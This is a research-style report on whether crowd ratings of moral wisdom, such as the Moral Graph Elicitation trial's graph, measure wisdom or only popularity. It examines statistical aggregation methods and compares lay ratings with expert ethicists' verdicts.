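# Validating Crowd Ratings of Moral Wisdom Without a Ground Truth

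## What crowd ratings of wisdom are, and why popularity could explain them

Crowd ratings of moral wisdom are pooled judgments from many ordinary people about which of two values is wiser to act on in a given situation. Interest in them comes largely from artificial intelligence. People ask chatbots about their children, health and faith, so chatbot companies have to decide which considerations should shape the replies, and one option is to ask the public.

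A vote would select whichever value most people already hold, and few would argue that the most common moral view is always the best. Some researchers therefore ask people which of two values is wiser, hoping the combined answers will show more than which value is most popular.

Suppose most raters say that value B is wiser than value A. They may have recognized that B is wiser, or more of them may have already held B and judged their own value to be the wiser one. The majority alone can't show which explanation is right. A survey could check people's estimates of a mountain's height, but there is no comparable measurement for checking their judgments of moral wisdom.

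### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe a method of this kind called Moral Graph Elicitation. It produces a moral graph, a map of values in which an arrow from one value to another means that most raters judged the second wiser in a stated situation. They wanted an alternative to averaging values or counting votes for them, which they thought would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They argue that people learn over time what matters to them, and that an average discards that learning.

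The process begins with an interview. A participant picks a contentious question that someone might ask ChatGPT and says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Many people start with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then steers them towards what they themselves pay attention to when they make that sort of choice. It may ask about an episode from their own life or about somebody they admire. From the answers it compiles a short list of things to attend to, leaving out those that are merely instrumental. If someone were choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, for example, the list would include whether the room allows an intimate conversation, because that expresses something the person cherishes, but not whether the place is open.

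The list, a title and a one-line summary make up a "values card", which the participant can edit until it fits. A language model also merges cards that express the same value, so one card in the finished graph can represent many people.

The rest of this report uses two cards as an example. Both are about a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. "Inspiring Discipline" directs attention to role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. "Igniting Curiosity" directs attention to moments when someone's eyes light up, and to chances to guide them towards their passions.

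Next, GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to the other. It first works out what underlying concern the two values share, what has become clearer about the first value, and how each item on the first card should change as a result. For discipline and curiosity, in the context "When motivation is an issue", the shared concern is achievement and personal growth. The story's narrator used to push through routines and felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that took no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

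Each participant reads three such stories and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in each became wiser. Under the paper's definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second there. The new value might have clarified what was really important about the old one, or balanced it with other things that matter. The idea draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. It excludes cases where someone starts to care about a different good, such as a parent who moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two values.

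This definition describes what a person *considers* wiser and includes no standard beyond that person's judgment. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this because they want to describe moral learning one step at a time, without appeal to an ultimate rule such as maximizing happiness. The definition also concerns someone who has learned to live by the new value, whereas the raters judge a fictional person's change, which they may never have made themselves.

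If a majority agrees that the change was a gain in wisdom, the pair gets an arrow. An earlier account of the same project, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), describes a stricter rule. Raters could call the change a gain, a loss or a parallel concern, or say they were unsure. The team discarded a pair if a substantial minority thought the change went in the opposite direction or if the answers were too scattered. Of the 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, the team removed two because raters disagreed about direction.

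The last step scores the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. In its standard form the score of a value *v*, in a graph of *N* values, is

PR(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*u*)/L(*u*)

where the sum runs over every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, L(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. A value does well when arrows reach it from values that do well themselves. Say that raters place A above B, and D above A. Then A and D each have one arrow pointing at them, but the scores of B, A and D stand in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, because D also profits from A's victory over B. The paper compares this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, instead of holding a general election.

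So PageRank can give a high score to a value that few people would have named unprompted, but it can't correct an arrow that points to the wrong value. If raters had favoured the more familiar value in every pair, the top score would tend to go to a value at the end of a chain of increasingly familiar ones.

### The trial, and what came after it

OpenAI funded a trial of the method in 2023. The team used Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to recruit 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three scenarios: a Christian girl considering an abortion, the homework problem, and a request to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. With three stories per person, there were at most 1,500 votes, or an average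 of no more than 15 per arrow.

The institute's report stressed how much agreement the process uncovered. Republicans and Democrats who had voiced different values often agreed that some third value was wiser than either, and participants broadly agreed on curiosity over discipline. This agreement is politically interesting, but it is weaker evidence of wisdom, because a value could win votes in both parties just by being popular in both.

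The 2023 report announced plans for a much larger graph, with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world, but the institute's list of projects, *Research Applications*, later described the large graph then in progress as "synthetic". In a grant proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised a model trained on synthetic data, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers, but the final report on the grant gives no results. The institute did release a small model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), which it trained on synthetic conversations and published without a paper. Even a favourable evaluation by crowd workers would have shown only that people liked the model's replies, not that the arrows in the original graph pointed the right way.

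*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions need a more structured account of values than preferences or free text can supply, and presents Moral Graph Elicitation as an example. It describes the 2023 trial again but adds no new ratings. In a table of problems, it calls its family of approaches "still mostly theoretical", and it lists as an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. In February 2026 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* called for a structured way to compare and revise the values in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, also without new data. None of the twelve most popular posts on the institute's blog, which date from August 2023 to February 2026, announces a second graph built from people's ratings.

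The 2023 graph therefore appears to be the only one of its kind, and none of this later work compared the graph's arrows with an outside standard. The trial itself included the closest thing to such a comparison, a test of whether a value common among women who had had or considered an abortion rose in the ranking.

### What a check would have to show

People who design psychological tests use the term *ground truth* for a correct answer, known independently of the raters, against which ratings can be scored, such as the surveyor's figure for the mountain. There is no such answer for the arrow from discipline to curiosity.

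*Reliability* is how consistently ratings repeat. The arrow would be reliable if the same participants reread the astronomy story next month, or others like them read it, and the votes came out the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) notes that studies collecting people's moral views for use in AI typically survey each participant only once, so researchers seldom learn whether a person's answers would repeat.

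*Validity* is how well ratings reflect what they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong. Similarly, every new sample of Americans might prefer curiosity to discipline in children only because curiosity is more fashionable.

To assess validity without a ground truth, researchers compare the ratings with an outside standard, called a *criterion*, such as a separate verdict on the homework case from a panel of child psychologists. *AI and My Values* (2026) shows how a criterion can reveal a difference that reliability scores miss. The study compared a standard questionnaire covering 19 values with profiles that a language model had inferred from people's casual chats. The two had similar internal consistency, with median reliabilities of 0.72 for the questionnaire and 0.78 for the model. But when participants saw both charts of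 themselves without knowing which was which, 75% chose the questionnaire's as the better likeness. Their choice served as the criterion, though it was another judgment by the same people.

*Predictive validity* is how well ratings forecast something observed later. The arrow would have some if parents who switched from discipline to curiosity were still glad of it a year later. A test of a different method suggests how hard such forecasting can be. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and a model then used the transcripts to predict their decisions on value-laden questions. It did no better than a model that knew nothing about the person, and no better than always guessing the majority answer. The sample is small, and a values card isn't meant to forecast anyone's decisions, but wisdom ratings need the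 same comparison with the majority answer. If they forecast no better than a count of how many people hold each value, there is little reason to think they measure more than popularity.

### Why a tidy graph and contented participants are not enough

Klingefjord and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for their graph. It was coherent, with only one small cycle (a set of arrows that leads from one value through others back to itself). Participants also approved; 89%, for example, thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Both findings are internal evidence because they come from the same people and procedure as the ratings, so anything that biased the ratings could also have produced these findings.

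The graph's coherence counts against the possibility that raters answered at random, but not against the possibility that they favoured popular values. If raters ignored wisdom and always chose the more widely held value, every arrow would point from a less popular value to a more popular one. No chain of arrows could lead back to its start, so the graph would be perfectly coherent. The trial's graph also had few opportunities to be incoherent, because 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs and the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. According to the 2023 report, the team also does not draw arrows that would create a loop, so the graph is coherent partly by construction.

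Participants' approval has the same weakness, because a result that follows majority opinion will tend to please the majority. The 2023 report also acknowledges that participants were evaluating only the process, and none had used a model trained on the graph. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once such graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

The trial recorded how many interviews ended in each card, which is a rough measure of how common each value is. Comparing those counts with the arrows would be a natural first check, but the paper doesn't report doing this. Even a close match would be ambiguous, since a value may be common because people have recognized that it is wise.

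Popularity isn't the only rival explanation. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the software chose for each rater the stories closest in theme to that rater's own card. A participant who had just spent ten minutes explaining the importance of curiosity might well be shown a story that ends happily because someone embraces curiosity. If raters also approved of the opposite story, in which someone drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until a little discipline lets them finish something, their votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open how far a convincing story can sway people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has since added to the worry, because this method relies on a chatbot for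 both the interview and the story.

Better evidence has to come from outside the original raters and the procedure used to question them. It could come from panels chosen for their expertise or experience, raters in other cultures, people who rate the same values later, or predictions that turn out to be right.

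## What statistical theory can extract from the ratings alone

Outside evidence takes time and money to collect, so it would help if statistics could separate wisdom from popularity using only the raters' answers. Mathematicians have studied similar problems since the eighteenth century, and some of their methods can recover correct answers without an answer key. But each method relies on assumptions about the raters that are hard to defend for moral questions.

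### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet gave the oldest argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose a question has two answers, one correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

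If three raters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, their majority has a 0.648 chance of being right. This is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The majority's chance rises to 0.79 with 15 raters, the most that an average arrow in the 2023 moral graph could have had, and to 0.98 with 101.

If each rater instead has a 0.4 chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority a 0.352 chance of being right with three raters, 0.21 with 15 and 0.02 with 101, so adding people makes a wrong majority more likely. The vote count can't distinguish this crowd from one whose raters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, because both produce majorities of about 60%.

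Most people in a well-educated crowd can be wrong about a particular question. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, reports asking three groups at MIT and Princeton whether a named city was the capital of each of the 50 American states. Questions like whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania cause trouble because people remember it as a large, historic city and conclude that it must be the capital, which is Harrisburg. For several states, the majority was wrong in all three groups. Those majority answers were reliable but not valid, and a fourth group would probably have made the same mistakes.

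The theorem also needs independence, meaning that one rater's errors have no common cause with another's. Suppose that persuasive stories mislead people on 30% of the questions, so that each rater has a 0.32 chance of being right on those and a 0.72 chance on the rest. The average rater is still right 60% of the time, as before. But as the group grows, its majority vote becomes right on almost all of the easier questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 70%. Shared errors of this kind are a real possibility for the moral graph, since GPT-4 wrote all the stories.

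Raters can share a bias even when each of them reasons well. McCoy also describes a study in which 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether each of 90 modern artworks was worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive pieces are rare and sensibly guessed low when unsure, so the vote counted that shared knowledge 20 times. Raters of the homework story could likewise all start from the reasonable belief that enthusiasm is better than drudgery, and the tally would count that belief once per rater.

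### Marbles, oxen and moral questions

Condorcet's theorem is about questions with correct answers. Whether it also applies to moral judgments came up in an exchange about Delphi, an AI system that predicts what people will say about everyday conduct. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Delphi*, 2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments, most of them from crowdworkers. It answers, for example, that killing a bear is wrong but killing a bear to save a child is okay.

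In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to treating moral judgments as estimates to be averaged. They cited Francis Galton's 1907 account of a contest in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. An ox has one weight, which anyone with a scale can check. They argued that morality has no such verifiable answer, so it is a "category error" to treat it the same way. They added that an average of moral judgments often just reflects the majority or the status quo, such as the hostility to Roma people that most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they wrote that systems like Delphi can at best approximate the judgments of the population they were trained on.

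In a revision of their Delphi paper that responds to critics, Jiang and colleagues compare moral judgment to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. One guess may be far off, but the average of many is usually closer. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, could therefore argue that pooling many moral judgments brings us closer to the truth. Jiang and colleagues take no position on this argument, and note that anti-realists could treat the same averages as a first approximation to a morality that people construct.

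Realism alone is not enough to support the marble argument, however. Averaging works on the jar because some people guess too high and others too low. If the glass magnifies the marbles and everyone guesses high, the average will be high as well. A realist would have to show that moral errors scatter around the truth, but in the case of prejudice against Roma people, they mostly lean the same way.

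That example also somewhat weakens the charge of a category error. If those majorities are mistaken, there is something for them to be mistaken about, and it makes sense to ask how often moral raters are right. Talat and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can check how often they are right. A researcher can estimate *p* for people who guess the weights of oxen by weighing a few oxen, but would already need some of the correct moral answers to estimate it for moral raters.

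Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, concede that a model like Delphi, trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments, is open to their "systemic, shared prejudices." Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on new examples 92.8% of the time, but a model can score well by reproducing the crowd's errors along with its insights. The team exposed these prejudices by comparing Delphi's answers with an outside standard, the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while varying the group of people in question. The answers conflicted with the declaration in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as homeless people.

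### Working out an answer key from agreement

A simple majority gives everyone the same weight. If the same people answer many questions, statisticians can improve on it by using information about who tends to agree with whom.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients when nobody knows the true diagnoses. The method starts with a provisional answer key, usually the majority's answers. It scores each rater against that key, then computes a new key that gives more weight to the votes of high-scoring raters. The new key changes the scores, so the two steps repeat until the scores and the key stabilize.

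In the simplest version, where a question has two equally likely answers and rater *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the rater's vote has the weight

log( *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) )

Suppose one rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 says yes and two with estimated accuracies of 0.6 say no. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of yes, and the other two each give odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the model's probability of yes is 80%, even though the majority said no.

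Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder developed a similar idea for anthropology in 1986, under the name cultural consensus theory. An anthropologist might ask villagers which illnesses are contagious, wanting to know what the local culture holds and having no way to mark the answers. The theory supposes that each informant either knows the culture's answer, with a probability *D* called their competence, or guesses. On a true-or-false question, informants *i* and *j* will agree if both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. Their rate of agreement is therefore

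*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2

which rearranges to *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m*ᵢⱼ − 1. Say that Ana and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla on 72.5%, and Ben and Carla on 70%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.81, so hers is 0.9, and it follows that Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's 0.5. The anthropologist has graded all three without an answer key, and can weight their answers accordingly.

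This result is based only on agreement between informants. If all three had learned from the same mistaken healer, the figures would be identical, and "competence" would measure how well each had absorbed the mistake. Dawid and Skene's model has the same limitation. If every answer in the key were reversed, and each rater's accuracy were reversed too, so that a rater who was right 90% of the time was instead wrong 90% of the time, the model would predict exactly the same votes. To choose between the two versions, an analyst has to assume, as Condorcet did, that the raters are mostly right.

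When most people share an error, these methods also penalize those who avoid it. A student who knows that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg is rated less competent if most of the class answers Philadelphia. One such question has little effect, but if there are many, the methods rate the best-informed people as the least competent. They would have given an abolitionist in a slaveholding town a low score on a questionnaire about slavery.

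McCoy and Prelec (2017) observe in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* that cultural consensus models and related models are still designed to find the consensus answer. That is the right target for an anthropologist. Applied to wisdom ratings, these methods would give a cleaner estimate of what a population regards as wise, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the ratings are valid. They would also need more data than the 2023 trial produced, because three stories per person are too few to estimate anyone's competence.

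*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to moral judgments, with language models in place of human raters. The study used 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Several models, now a few generations old, scored how acceptable the conduct in each dilemma was under five moral theories, on a scale from 0 to 1. A method descended from Dawid and Skene's then estimated each model's reliability and combined the scores into a consensus.

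The team measured success by agreement with that consensus, to which every model had contributed. It says it aims for "coherence over correctness". To test robustness, the team added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. This badly distorted a simple average but hardly affected the weighted consensus, which shows that the method can discount noise. Because random answers have no bias in common with the others, the test doesn't show whether the method can discount shared biases, which language models that learned from much the same text may well have.

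Yuan and colleagues also adjusted a dissenting model, Llama 2 13B, to bring it closer to the others. In one test, its agreement with the consensus on questions of duty rose from about 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. If Llama had been right and the others wrong, the adjustment would have made it worse, but its score would still have risen. Yuan and colleagues leave open what would make one moral consensus better than another, and suggest external validation as one way to find out.

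### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer when only an informed minority gives it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), which McCoy's thesis incorporates. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

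Suppose 60% of respondents say yes and predict, on average, that 80% of people will say yes. The other 40% say no and predict, on average, that 70% will say yes. The mean prediction for yes is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76%, but only 60% said yes. No was expected to get 24% and got 40%, so the method selects no, even though most respondents said yes.

The question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" shows why this might work. People who think it is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, so they also predict a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted because some people know the right answer.

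The general argument compares the actual world with one where the other answer is correct. An answer should attract more votes if it is true than if it is false. Respondents aren't sure which world they are in, so their predictions fall between the votes they would expect in each. The correct answer's real vote is at the top of that range, so the average prediction underestimates it.

McCoy also proves that votes alone can't identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational voters, and that asking voters how confident they are doesn't help. This bears directly on wisdom ratings, and the two invented questions below show the problem.

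| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that "yes" is correct | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would vote yes if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
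| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so only the predictions distinguish them. A moral graph built from yes, no and not-sure votes contains no such predictions, and more voters or cleverer weighting couldn't replace them.

The method was tested on 490 questions with known answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, and art prices, with between 20 and 51 respondents per study. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 210 questions where respondents also stated their confidence, McCoy's thesis reports 21.1% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting, although a news report from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives 24.2%.

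The improvement varied widely around the average. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split almost evenly. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in the MIT report that if everyone predicts a 50–50 split, the method returns the majority's answer. It can overturn a majority only if respondents have some idea of what other people think.

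### What the method would require of a moral question

The method can work on the homework case only if more respondents would vote for curiosity if it really is wiser than if it isn't. The truth affects votes about state capitals because some people have looked at a map. How it would affect votes on a moral question is less obvious. Many philosophers hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, and if so, it is unclear what respondents would be imagining if they pictured a world in which cruelty was fine. The homework case is more promising because part of it is factual. Some parents have tried strict routines and some have followed their child's interests, and the results could inform their votes as a map informs votes about capitals.

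Respondents also need to know roughly how common each opinion is. McCoy discusses an objection about a secret sect whose leader has announced that the world will end tomorrow. Suppose the sect makes up 10% of the population and its members know this, but everyone else puts the figure at 2%. The mean prediction is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8%, so the sect's belief is far more popular than predicted and the method selects it. Outsiders also misjudge the size of many groups with shared moral views. The method could select the views of a parenting movement that had grown quietly online for the same reason, whether or not its advice was good.

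The opposite error is possible too. In the worked example, the 40% who said no realized that they were in the minority. If they had found their view so obvious that they predicted only 20% would say yes, the mean prediction would have dropped to 56% and the method would have selected yes. People tend to project their own choices onto others. McCoy and Prelec cite an experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" predicted that 61% of students would do it, while those who refused predicted 30%. Moderate projection is rational, since one's own reaction is some evidence about other people's, and the method allows for it. But strong moral convictions may make people unusually bad at imagining that others disagree.

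McCoy restricts the theory to beliefs and excludes preferences. Moral Graph Elicitation asks raters whether the person in a story became wiser. This is worded as a question about belief, but a rater may answer it by saying which person they would rather be.

None of the seven studies in the 2017 paper included a moral question, although McCoy suggests using the method for legal disputes and for panels that judge scientific or artistic merit. A related technique, the Bayesian truth serum, pays people more for answers that prove surprisingly common. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in 2012 to encourage psychologists to admit to questionable research practices, not to work out which practices were wrong. The reported reductions in error all come from questions with an answer key, and nobody could calculate a reduction in a moral trial that lacked one.

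The prediction question would still be worth adding to a future moral graph, and it would take raters only a few seconds per story. If raters preferred curiosity just because everyone knows it is fashionable, they should predict that it will win, and its share of the vote should not exceed their predictions. A vote well above the predictions would count against that explanation, but it would not rule out that curiosity was simply more popular than raters realized, as with the sect.

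### Testing whether ratings add anything to prevalence

Statistics can't validate the ratings without outside evidence, but it can help interpret that evidence. Suppose a panel of child psychologists judges the same pairs of values as the public, and the two groups tend to agree. Both groups may be recognising the wiser value in each pair, or they may be favouring the more common one, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that the ratings measure wisdom.

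The minimum test is a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things go together once a third has been taken into account. For each pair of values it needs three numbers: the share of raters who called the second value wiser (R), the strength of the experts' preference for it (E), and how much more common it is than the first (P). The trial's count of interviews ending in each card could supply the last of these. If *r* stands for the ordinary correlation between two of them, the partial correlation between ratings and experts is

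*r*(RE, holding P fixed) = ( *r*RE − *r*RP × *r*EP ) / √[ (1 − *r*RP²)(1 − *r*EP²) ]

In an invented example, ratings correlate 0.50 with the experts' verdicts, which researchers might well report as encouraging. Ratings also correlate 0.80 with prevalence, and the experts' verdicts correlate 0.60 with it. Controlling for prevalence, the partial correlation between ratings and verdicts is (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60) / √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.02 / 0.48, or about 0.04. The ratings therefore add almost nothing to the prediction of the experts' verdicts that a count of how many people hold each value would give.

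If the experts had been less inclined to favour common values, so that their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.20 with prevalence, the same 0.50 correlation between ratings and experts would yield a partial correlation of about 0.58. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only the agreement between ratings and experts.

The test's most serious weakness is that a poor measure of prevalence makes ratings look better than they are. If only 70% of the variation in measured prevalence were real, the correlations with prevalence in the first example would shrink from 0.80 and 0.60 to about 0.67 and 0.50, and the partial correlation would rise from 0.04 to about 0.26. The increase would be due to popularity that the test had failed to remove. The 2023 trial would be vulnerable to this because it had only about six participants per card (500 participants across 85 cards). A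 separate survey asking a large sample which values they hold would measure prevalence better.

Sample size also matters, because with 100 pairs a partial correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.24. The sample should include pairs that received no arrow, since leaving them out would remove most of the cases where raters rejected the second value.

A result near zero would show that the ratings had added nothing detectable to a count of how many people hold each value, which is a serious problem for a method meant to improve on voting. It would not prove that the ratings are worthless, since some values may be common because they are wise, and holding prevalence fixed removes that wisdom too. A clearly positive result would show that raters and experts share something besides a liking for widespread values. That could be moral insight or a similar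 education, so the result's worth depends on who the experts are and how they reach their verdicts.

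## Agreement with ethicists and other expert panels

An obvious way to check wisdom ratings is to compare them with the judgments of people who study or practise ethics for a living. A researcher could show the homework pair to 20 ethicists and count how many also preferred curiosity to discipline. Nobody appears to have done this with the pairs in the 2023 moral graph, so the evidence has to come from studies in which experts judged other moral material. Experts here are people chosen for their training or office, such as academic ethicists, clergy, and clinical ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on difficult cases.

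### One set of advice, judged by the public and by a panel

The closest study used The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 of these questions and had GPT-4 write a second answer to each. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists the questions. One involved a man who had never told his spouse that he lived on a trust fund paying $25,000 a month, and another involved four friends with two Taylor Swift tickets to share. The column published all 20 questions after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. The team also gave it one sample of his writing to keep differences in style from deciding the comparison.

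The judges were 100 participants from Prolific, 69 MBA students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of the two sources did not differ significantly, with GPT-4 scoring 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others saw both answers side by side, without knowing who had written them, and picked the more useful one.

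| Group | Number of choices | Share choosing GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 517 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% |
| Expert panel | 110 | 55.5% |

The experts' figure lies between those of the two lay groups, but this is weak evidence that experts and the public see moral advice in much the same way. Only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts could like GPT-4's answers much less than the public does, or much more.

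Overall shares also can't show whether two groups agree about particular cases. Suppose most of the public prefers GPT-4's answer on 12 of the 20 questions and most of the experts prefer it on 11. They might agree on as few as three questions or as many as 19, and would agree on about ten by chance. Validating wisdom ratings requires measuring agreement case by case. The team has published its raw data, so someone could calculate this, but the panel's 110 choices come to only five or six per question.

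The panel also did not say which course of action was wiser. Even if both answers to the trust-fund question advised the man to tell his spouse, a judge would still have to call one of them more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants judged the advice and its delivery together.

The same team ran a larger experiment with 642 online participants and no experts. Participants who knew each answer's source chose GPT-4's 46.8% of the time, while those who saw the same answers unlabelled chose it 53.7% of the time. Labels can evidently change how people judge the same moral advice. If raters knew that child psychologists favoured curiosity, some might agree out of deference, so both groups need to judge blind in any comparison with experts.

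*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared a model's advice with Appiah's, but without an expert panel. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators recruited online rated the advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more moral than his. This could mean that the ethicist gave worse advice than the model, or that the evaluators failed to recognize the better advice. Using the ratings to decide between these explanations would assume that lay ratings are valid.

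Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Nearly 300 American adults thought GPT-4's explanations of why an act was wrong were better than those written by students in an introductory philosophy course. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. Again, no expert judged the explanations.

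### How steady expert verdicts are

Expert verdicts are a poor standard if they depend on how a case is presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

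Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophers would do better if they knew the puzzles well and had time to think. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They judged versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know. In the Switch version, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push version, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. A third version replaces the push with a lever that drops the victim onto the track.

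Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other versions, so order alone moved its average rating from slightly good to slightly bad. Order affected professors specializing in ethics no less than anyone else. When Switch came first, 26% of them gave it the same rating as the other case they saw, compared with 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42% to 52%, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

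Wording had a larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In problems like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they stated how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

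Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took up to twice as long as the rest, but order and wording influenced them no less.

These puzzles are short and artificial, and working on an ethical problem for years, as an ethicist might, is quite different from filling in a questionnaire. Training may also help a little. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

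Biases that experts share with the public can make the two groups agree for the wrong reason. If philosophers and laypeople all read Push before Switch, both groups will judge Switch more harshly, which will bring their verdicts closer together. A panel that read the same GPT-4 stories as the moral graph's raters could be swayed by them in the same way. It would be safer to give the panel only the two values cards, in random order.

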